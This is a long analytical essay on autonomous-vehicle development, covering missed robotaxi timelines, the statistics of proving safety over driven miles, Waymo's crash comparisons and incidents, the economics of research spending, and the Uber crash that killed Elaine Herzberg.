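Executives also had reasons to name an early date. A company with a distant date would have found it harder to raise money or to hire engineers whom its rivals also wanted. Tesla could also sell its software in advance, and Brooks says many buyers paid because they expected their own cars to earn money as taxis. Missing a date had few consequences. In 2023, Tesla investors sued over Musk's timelines. A judge dismissed the case the following year, agreeing with the company that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for investors to rely on.

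Rivals seem to have copied one another's dates. Baidu, Toyota and Honda all chose 2020, and Ford and Lyft chose 2021, although they had different technology and were at different stages. Independent engineering estimates would probably have varied more. The similar dates are only circumstantial evidence of copying, because 2020 is a round number and companies often plan five years ahead. But a carmaker that announced 2030 would have been telling its shareholders that it was ten years behind its rivals.

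Journalists and analysts then left out the conditions when they repeated the promises. The Guardian told its readers that they would be permanent backseat drivers by 2020. Rinehart writes that Toyota and Honda had said they would be "pumping out self-driving cars by 2020", but Toyota planned automated driving on highways, with a driver aboard. He also cites a Business Insider projection of 10 million autonomous vehicles by 2020, but the projection counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver. That describes Level 2, and carmakers did go on to sell millions of Level 2 cars.

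Other forecasters treated these dates as settled. The World Economic Forum estimated in 2016 that driverless vehicles would produce $67 billion in economic value and $3.1 trillion in benefits to society by 2021. Waymo's public driverless service still operated only in the Phoenix area when 2021 began.

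## Why the last errors take the longest to remove

A short demonstration is weak evidence that a driverless car is ready. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. It has about a 90% chance of finishing a 100-mile demonstration without one (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Waymo says its fleet drives more than four million miles a week. At the same error rate, its cars would make about 4,000 dangerous mistakes a week.

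### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Human drivers are harder to match than their reputation suggests. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or about one person for every 92 million miles driven. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they could match that rate.

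Let R be the chance of a failure in any one mile. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Rn) when R is small. This is also the chance that a car with failure rate R would pass the test by luck. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below R has to drive far enough to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

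e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the car has to go about three times the distance in which one failure would be expected. For deaths:

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that a hundred self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

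This is the most favorable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing. Testing a car that is somewhat safer than people but still kills some would take much more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a car with 20% fewer deaths is safer than human drivers. They would need 215 billion miles for a car with 5% fewer deaths.

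*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates of this kind rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that formula doesn't use the bell curve. It does matter for a car much safer than human drivers. If the car cut deaths by 80%, RAND's bell-curve formula gives about 180 million miles, whereas the exact probabilities for rare events give about 580 million. The objection to the method is right, but the correction increases the miles needed for proof in this case.

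Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles by late October 2026, according to a statement by Alphabet's chief executive in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That exceeds the 275 million miles RAND's test requires if no one dies, but people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

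Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, though it has for more common events. RAND estimates that detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for the injury rate and 65 million for the rate of reported crashes.

### A model of the long tail

Rare failures are also slow to remove, because engineers can't fix a problem they don't know about. Most of the remaining failures come from the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that each occur rarely.

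In a simple model, the most common kind of failure happens once every 1,000 miles, and each kind after that happens half as often as the one before, without end. Engineers fix each kind permanently as soon as it first occurs. The numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Kinds of failure fixed | Average miles between the failures that remain | Average miles for the next kind to appear |
|---|---|---|
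| 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 512,000 | 1 million |
| 15 | 16 million | 33 million |
| 18 | 131 million | 262 million |

Each repair halves the failure rate, so the next kind of failure takes twice as many miles to appear. The tenth kind typically appears after about half a million miles and the eighteenth after 131 million. The engineers therefore find ten of the eighteen problems in the first 0.4% of the distance. Fast early progress, like that between the first two desert races, is a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take.

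They also have to check that a repair worked. By the formula above, if they used only road driving, they would need another 390 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the eighteenth kind of error was gone.

A larger fleet greatly shortens the wait for rare failures. The eighteenth kind of failure would have taken more than 600 years to appear at the pace of Google's early cars, but it takes less than eight months at four million miles a week.

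The model probably understates the difficulty, because it has only one kind of failure at each level of rarity. On real roads, rare events seem to be more varied than common ones. Suppose that each successive level of rarity has twice as many kinds of failure, each a quarter as common. Each halving of the failure rate then takes four times as many miles and twice as many repairs as the one before.

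### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led computer vision work for Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes the same problem as a "march of nines". Each added nine, such as going from 90% reliability to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. In an October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that every nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

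Measured by deaths per mile, human drivers have almost eight nines of reliability, while the car that makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles has three. If Karpathy is right, its developers still have most of their work left after a perfect demonstration.

Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is compatible with a model in which the miles keep growing. In the table, each tenfold improvement takes three or four more repairs, however rare the remaining errors are. If all repairs are about equally difficult, the work per nine stays the same, while the miles needed to find the problems grow tenfold.

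The two conflict if rarer failures are more varied. Each nine then takes ten times as many repairs as the last, and the effort per nine can stay constant only if one software change fixes many kinds of failure. A learned system might allow this, if learning from one strange obstacle helps it handle others. But Karpathy's claim is an experienced engineer's impression, and he was unsure even how many nines Tesla had gained.

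### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's newest comparison of its crash rates with human benchmarks covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It uses the same approach as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered the first 56.7 million miles.

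Waymo uses the reports that federal regulators require to count every relevant crash in which one of its cars was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. Its human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a county. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to compensate. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

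The counts in the table are approximate and worked out from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are calculated with the standard exact formula for counts of rare events, as if the human rate were known precisely.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
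| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The estimated reduction in serious injuries has been stable. It was 92% after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) put it at 94% after 220 million. Reductions this large are not due to chance, so if the comparison is badly wrong, the fault must lie in the data or the benchmark.

Independent researchers have checked part of Waymo's safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes involving Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

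The two studies differ on San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found only 35% fewer crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Waymo reports the opposite pattern for injury crashes, with 90% fewer in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The studies measured different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the smaller reduction IIHS found in San Francisco. But Waymo's human benchmark for the city is also unusually high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, and a benchmark that is too high would exaggerate the reduction. Both studies suggest that Waymo is safer than human drivers in San Francisco, but how much safer is still very uncertain.

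Empty cars may also bias the comparison. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard, so on those miles there is nobody inside to hurt. This probably explains little of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which addresses the concern about old cars. The study found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models. A comparison with sober drivers alone isn't yet possible because nobody has good data on their mileage.

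Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made a different objection in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the total combines the records of many different systems. A bad update last month would hardly show in an average over 271 million miles. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes per version to draw firm conclusions. Both points are correct, so the public can't verify the safety of the current software from its crash record and has to rely partly on the company's own pre-release tests.

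Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Waymo did much less well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so in most of the 88 the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Better software can prevent only some of those crashes, for example by making the car brake more gently.

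### Failures that appeared as the fleet grew

A car can fail badly without hitting anything, and the crash comparison leaves out such failures. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) makes this point about rider safety, but it applies to traffic too. Three problems that Waymo had in 2025 and 2026 also show where the simple model of the long tail is too optimistic.

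On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by its own account they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

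The engineers had prepared for a single dark traffic signal, which is an ordinary event. They could have tested one a thousand times without finding this problem, because it arose only when many cars needed help at the same time. Both RAND's formula and the long-tail model assume that failures are independent. Human drivers mostly fail independently, but thousands of cars with the same software and support staff can all fail on the same evening.

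In Austin, the school district counted at least 19 cases in the fall of 2025 in which Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall the next month, but the district recorded more cases after the update. Stopped school buses are common, and any driving instructor would have thought to test for them. The model assumes that engineers fix a kind of failure permanently once they find it, but Waymo's engineers knew about this one and had video of it, and their first fix still didn't eliminate it.

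Waymo had the same difficulty on freeways, in the episode that led to California's ban in November 2026. It tested on freeways for years before offering the public freeway rides in the state in November 2025. The following May, incidents in construction zones led to a first restriction, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), and changed the software. It began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

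The Highway 101 incident came just over three months later. Separately, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Sataua reports that California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows its cars can detect and safely respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By then Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

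The crash results come from other streets and still stand, but this shows how little a good record in one part of the operational design domain can prove about another. A construction crew on a freeway works close to fast traffic, and a car that enters the closure could kill several people even if the first few cars that entered hit nobody.

### What money speeds up

With more money, a company can run more cars and drive more miles, so it meets rare events and collects the evidence for a statistical comparison sooner. But driverless cars have to be good enough for public roads first, so a company can't use a huge fleet of them to find its early mistakes. It can use safety drivers instead, but then it has to pay one for each car.

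Money also buys simulation. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles, many times what its cars have driven on roads. In a simple simulation, engineers replay a recorded drive, and the other vehicles move as they did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company considers this insufficient and prefers closed-loop simulation, in which the other traffic reacts. If the car brakes, for example, a simulated driver behind it brakes too. Engineers can then repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes and without risk to anyone.

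Staged tests do something similar with real cars. A crew can set up cones, a flashing arrow and a parked truck on a closed road and send the car through at different speeds, at night and in rain. Engineers might otherwise wait months for the same scene to occur by chance. More money pays for more crews and closed roads, so more tests can run at the same time.

Money does not reliably buy knowledge of which events to test. Waymo says that simulation helps it discover rare events before its cars encounter them. This is plausible when an event is a new combination of familiar parts, such as a cyclist swerving around a double-parked van in heavy rain. It is much less likely when the cause is something the engineers did not think to simulate. To find the problem that stopped its cars in San Francisco, Waymo would have had to simulate both the traffic and the workload of its remote staff during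 a citywide power cut.

Simulation can't replace road testing either, because engineers decide how often each event occurs in it. A million simulated construction zones can show how well a car handles the zones engineers designed, but not how many real zones are different. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and staged tests because road miles were too slow, but still concluded that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale. They proposed pilot programs that let regulators tighten or relax the rules as evidence comes in, and California's two freeway restrictions roughly follow that pattern.

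A bigger fleet will reveal the unknown events sooner. If each of Waymo's planned 20,000 cars drives as much as its cars do now, a failure that happens once in 131 million miles would occur about every six weeks until engineers fixed it.

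## When more money speeds up a technology and when it does not

More money brings a fleet to its next rare failure sooner, but engineers still have to work out how to fix it. Economists have studied how spending turns into progress in many other industries. They usually start from an equation called the knowledge production function, in a form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

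Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research, counted in researchers or in money adjusted for wages. δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more research. φ (phi) measures how earlier progress affects later progress. It is positive if existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier, and negative if the next discovery is harder because researchers have already made the easy ones.

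Doubling the research multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, progress becomes twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it becomes 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as fast, so a project takes 71% of the original time and costs 41% more in total. Finishing in half the time is much more expensive:

| λ | Speed after doubling the research | Researchers needed to finish in half the time | Total cost of finishing in half the time |
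|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times as many | The same |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times as many | 2 times as much |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times as many | 16 times as much |

λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", or when the best people already have jobs in the field and new recruits are less able. The earlier estimates that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists range from about 0.1 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5. A rule of thumb from software engineering is near the bottom of that range. In a model that Larry Putnam developed in the 1970s, which Communications of the ACM describes, halving the schedule takes 16 times the effort. That is the same as a λ of 0.2.

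All these estimates are uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that the data often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research makes no difference. One reason is that it is unclear what to count as research effort. For example, a study of chess programs could count only the people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and the first group can grow much faster than the second.

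### Moore's law

Over several decades φ matters as much as λ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the semiconductor industry's research effort grew 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971. Other ways of counting the industry's research put the increase between 8-fold and 26-fold.

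The extra money was still speeding up progress. If λ is 1, a φ of about 0.8 fits these figures, and the equation then gives an estimate that, with research effort kept at its 1971 level, the industry would have needed about eight years to double the number of transistors by 2014. If λ is 0.5, it would have needed about five. Chipmakers paid for 18 times as much research, and the doubling took two years.

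They also had 43 years to build up that effort. Bloom and colleagues point out that λ may be lower in a sudden surge than in a gradual expansion, because an industry that tries to double its research in one year will hire weaker people and duplicate more work. Investment in driverless cars grew from one large project to about thirty in a few years.

### Steps that have to wait

In the production function, enough money can buy any speed, however low λ is (unless it is zero). Real projects also contain steps that cannot start until others have finished. Let s be the share of a project's time that these steps take up. If a larger budget makes everything else n times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

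1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a fraction s of the work on a project has to happen in sequence, more money can make the project at most 1/s times as fast. For example, if a quarter of the work is sequential, making the rest ten times as fast makes the whole project about three times as fast, and an unlimited budget makes it four times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with many processors.

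Some of the work on driverless cars has to happen in sequence. A company can work on a hundred failures at once, but engineers have to find, diagnose, fix and check each one in that order. Some failures also stay hidden until engineers have fixed others. For example, a car that used to stop at every construction zone may, once it can drive through them, fail to follow a worker directing traffic by hand.

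### The price of haste

People often learn less from a rushed project, even when money can shorten every step. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) calls this effect "time compression diseconomies". In one of its examples, a British lord tells an American that a perfect lawn takes seed, fertilizer and watering, kept up for five centuries. In another, business students may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if the school doubles every input except time.

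Dierickx and Cool compare a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Spending more opens the tap wider at once, but the tub still takes time to fill, and it leaks as old knowledge goes out of date. They argue that steady research spending over a whole period adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half the time. If λ is 0.5 and φ is ignored, the rushed program produces about 71% as much for the same money.

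Haste can still be a bargain. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered a project with ten possible solutions, each with a 20% chance of working. Suppose that each takes a year and $1 million to try:

- A laboratory that tries all ten at once has an 89% chance of success within a year and spends $10 million.
- A laboratory that tries them one at a time, stopping at the first success, has the same 89% chance. It takes about four and a half years on average and spends about $4.5 million.

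Here, slightly more than twice the money makes the project more than four times as fast. Scherer showed that the cost rises ever more steeply as the schedule shortens, and that hurrying is worthwhile when the benefits of success are large. Investors who expected robotaxis to replace much of private driving therefore had a defensible reason to spend more to finish sooner.

But more money speeds up the laboratory's work only because the laboratory can list ten solutions that might work. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and with more assistants he could have tested them sooner. In an idea-limited field, nobody can write such a list, or the right answer isn't on it. The solutions also have to differ, because a flaw shared by all ten would make them all fail. By 2020 about thirty companies were developing driverless cars, but most had chosen similar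 sensors and relied on detailed maps, so their chances of success were far from independent.

There is some direct evidence on how much it costs to move faster. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated the trade-off between time and cost for 29 new products. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of 20 projects to build factories abroad with American technology, found that cost was more sensitive to time when nobody had used the technology commercially before. Both samples are small, but the second result is what we would expect if rushing is most wasteful while people are still learning how a technology works.

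### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after allowing for the rising cost of research. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen saw no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research. They cited *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, in which Sachs found that the number of papers from American biomedical laboratories grew steadily but did not jump as he had expected.

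Papers are a crude measure, because a trivial finding counts as much as a new treatment and some of the research took years to publish. A small increase over several years could also easily be missed in a trend that was already rising. With 66% more research, progress should be 66% faster if λ is 1, 29% if it is 0.5 and only 11% if it is 0.2. The figures are therefore good evidence against a λ near 1, but not evidence that the money achieved nothing.

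Part of the money went into larger grants and a larger workforce. According to The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012), the average grant's annual budget rose from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009. Universities went into debt to expand, and applications for the NIH's standard research grant rose from about 24,240 in 1998 to 29,573 in 2003.

Then the budget stopped growing. By 2007 it bought almost 11% less research than at its peak, just as scientists who had trained during the boom were looking for grants. The success rate for applications fell from over 30% at the start of the surge to 20% by 2006. Scientists were soon writing roughly two proposals for every grant they won, which took time away from research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, concluded that one-time surges have sizable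 adjustment costs and that governments should increase research budgets smoothly.

### Five crash programs

Other surges in spending did much better. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, from 1942 to 1945, for roughly $2 billion. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and understood why a chain reaction would release so much energy. They did not know the best way to make the explosive material, so the project built plants for several methods at once, much as in Scherer's example. When one bomb design proved unsuitable for plutonium in 1944, the scientists were already studying another and moved most of their effort to it.

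Apollo put astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and cost about $25 billion. Rockets had already carried people into space when Kennedy set that goal. NASA also shortened testing by launching all three working stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight, instead of flying them one stage at a time.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and finished in 2003, about two years early. Biologists had known how to read DNA since the 1970s, and they could divide the genome among many laboratories. The money paid for more and better machines.

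Britain and the United States authorized their first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January. Governments paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, so production didn't have to wait for the trials. The trials still had to run until enough volunteers had caught the disease. Funding for more volunteers shortened that wait, and so did the rapid spread of the virus.

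The War on Cancer was disappointing in its early years. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and Congress roughly tripled the National Cancer Institute's budget over the next five years. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976, but the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. Smoking caused much of that rise, so the death rate understates what researchers achieved. Doctors did learn to cure most testicular cancers and many childhood leukemias. For most other cancers, they had no good treatment to improve, because nobody in 1971 knew what turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one.

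### Tests to apply in advance

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for predicting when research will solve a practical problem quickly. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes them:

1. The technology largely embodies the link between cause and effect, so that using it solves the problem.
2. People can judge the results by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria.
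3. The research improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

Their main example contrasts vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent a disease, and it works even in a badly run health system. Learning to read depends on the teacher, the child and the school, and after a century of research no teaching method has proved clearly best.

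The rules on cause and effect and on an existing core can be combined into one test, which is whether the technology relies on a principle already known to work in something like the required form. The Sun shows that fusion releases energy, for example, but not that anyone can build a fusion power station. The second test is whether there is a clear measure of success.

Two more tests follow from the economics of haste. The first is whether trials are fast and cheap, because people cannot correct mistakes they have not yet seen. Yaqub (2015) links much of the difference in how fast fields improve to the uneven growth of knowledge, and notes that learning from experiments is becoming more important. The second test is whether the main steps can run in parallel.

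| Program | Known working principle | Clear measure of success | Fast, cheap trials | Parallel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Early War on Cancer | For a few cancers | Partly | No | Partly |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo succeeded without cheap trials. Their engineers could calculate much of what a bomb or rocket would do before they built it, which made each expensive test more likely to succeed. Cheap trials matter more when nobody can calculate such things in advance, such as how a tumor or a crowd at a crosswalk will behave.

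These five programs are famous because of how they ended, so anyone who fills in the table today knows which ones worked and may conclude from a failure that an idea was missing. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the battery without a theory to guide him or an existing design to improve. They add that experts who assess a technology in advance often give vague and conflicting answers.

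Sometimes, though, people could judge beforehand whether more money would speed up a technology. Around the time of the National Cancer Act, the biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort against cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

Sarewitz and Nelson were less successful in applying their own rules. In *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008), according to Hill, they favored research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while air capture still removes a negligible share of emissions. The comparison is not quite fair, because solar power received far more money. But a solar panel would also have passed the tests in 2008, since it was a standard product that already worked and its success could be measured in cost per watt.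 A solar panel can pass the tests even though a whole energy system fails them, so a forecaster has to be careful about which problem to assess.

Money also pays for research that produces new ideas, so the line between input-limited and idea-limited is less sharp than the terms suggest. The chip industry's extra researchers had to keep finding new ideas to sustain Moore's law. Publicly funded research in the 1970s showed that cancer can start from changes in a cell's own genes, which eventually led to drugs that target those changes. But the money could not guarantee when results would come. An idea-limited field can therefore be an excellent investment for a government willing to wait 25 years, but a terrible one for a company that has promised a product in four years.

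### Driving in 2016

Driverless car technology would have passed some of these tests in 2016. The Urban Challenge and Google's road tests had shown that the principle worked, since a computer could drive a car for long stretches while a person watched. But no company had shown that the technology worked well enough to run a public taxi service with nobody at the wheel, and there was no settled method for the hardest part, predicting what other people would do.

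Nearly everyone would agree that a self-driving car should cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers do, but this measure of success was almost useless at the time. Google had driven less than half of one percent of the distance that RAND's test of the death rate required, and disengagement counts were not an adequate substitute.

Trials were fast and cheap for common mistakes. If a car braked too late at red lights, engineers would see the problem within a day and could test a correction the next morning. Trials were extremely slow for rare mistakes, and nobody could calculate the results in advance the way rocket engineers could. Much of the work, including mapping, simulation and sensor design, could run in parallel, but the cycle of finding, fixing and checking failures could not.

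The result also depended on what a company was trying to build. A car that could drive anywhere, in any weather, would have done badly on every test except perhaps the measure of success. A taxi confined to a sunny suburb with wide streets would have done better, because it would face fewer kinds of situations and its company could map every road. Waymo opened that kind of service around Phoenix in 2020.

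Someone who applied the tests in 2016 would have had good reason to doubt the promised dates, but little reason to think driverless cars were impossible. The production function gives a rough idea of how much the investment could have helped. Google's parent had spent an estimated $1.1 billion over about seven years, and the industry was later spending several billion dollars a year, so annual spending may have grown about twentyfold. That would make progress 4.5 times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only 1.8 times as fast if λ is 0.2. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because rival companies each paid for their own street maps and test miles.

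## Why Waymo lasted while Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's unit closed

Rival companies duplicated much of one another's work, which makes them easier to compare. Waymo, Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) all had strong engineers and billions of dollars. Of the four, only Waymo was still developing robotaxis by the end of 2024.

Waymo, Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's unit used similar technology. All four equipped their cars with cameras, radar and lidar and mapped the streets in advance. Each also built modular software, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers wrote many of the planning rules by hand.

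| | Uber ATG | Argo AI | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2015 | 2016 | 2013 | 2009 |
| Main owner | Uber | Ford and Volkswagen, 39% each | General Motors, about 90% by the end | Alphabet |
| Money | Spent $2.5 billion by 2020 | Raised $3.6 billion | Lost over $10 billion | Spent about $3.5 billion by early 2020 and has raised about $27 billion since |
| Highest valuation | $7.25 billion (2019) | $7.5 billion (2020) | Over $30 billion (2021) | $126 billion (2026) |
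| Furthest stage | Passenger rides with a safety driver | Driverless rides for its own employees | Paid driverless rides | Driverless service in 15 cities |
| Outcome | Went to Aurora in a deal announced in 2020 | Closed in 2022 | Lost its robotaxi funding in 2024 | Still growing, at a loss |

Investors valued the two leaders at about $30 billion each, Waymo in 2020 and Cruise in January 2021.

### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

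By March 2018, Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had more than 1,000 employees. In Tempe, Arizona, it had 40 test cars and 254 safety drivers, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which also gives the employee count.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at 44 miles an hour. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, from about 350 feet away. Even within the software's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in less than 150 feet. But the software kept changing its classification of her:

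| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
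| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and at that time it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

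When the software finally predicted a collision, it held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the engineers had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. They had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Uber was relying on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

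The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, had no safety division and rarely checked the videos of its drivers. In the fall of 2017, it had also cut the staff in each car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road.

The software faults were not especially hard to fix. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers already knew what had gone wrong, but the result suggests that preventing this crash did not require a new invention.

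Uber's testing never returned to its earlier scale. Investors valued ATG at $7.25 billion in April 2019, but that November it was limiting its testing to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles an hour. In December 2020, with the pandemic hurting its main business, Uber agreed to give the unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in the start-up in exchange for a stake of about 26%.

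### Argo AI and Ford's change of plan

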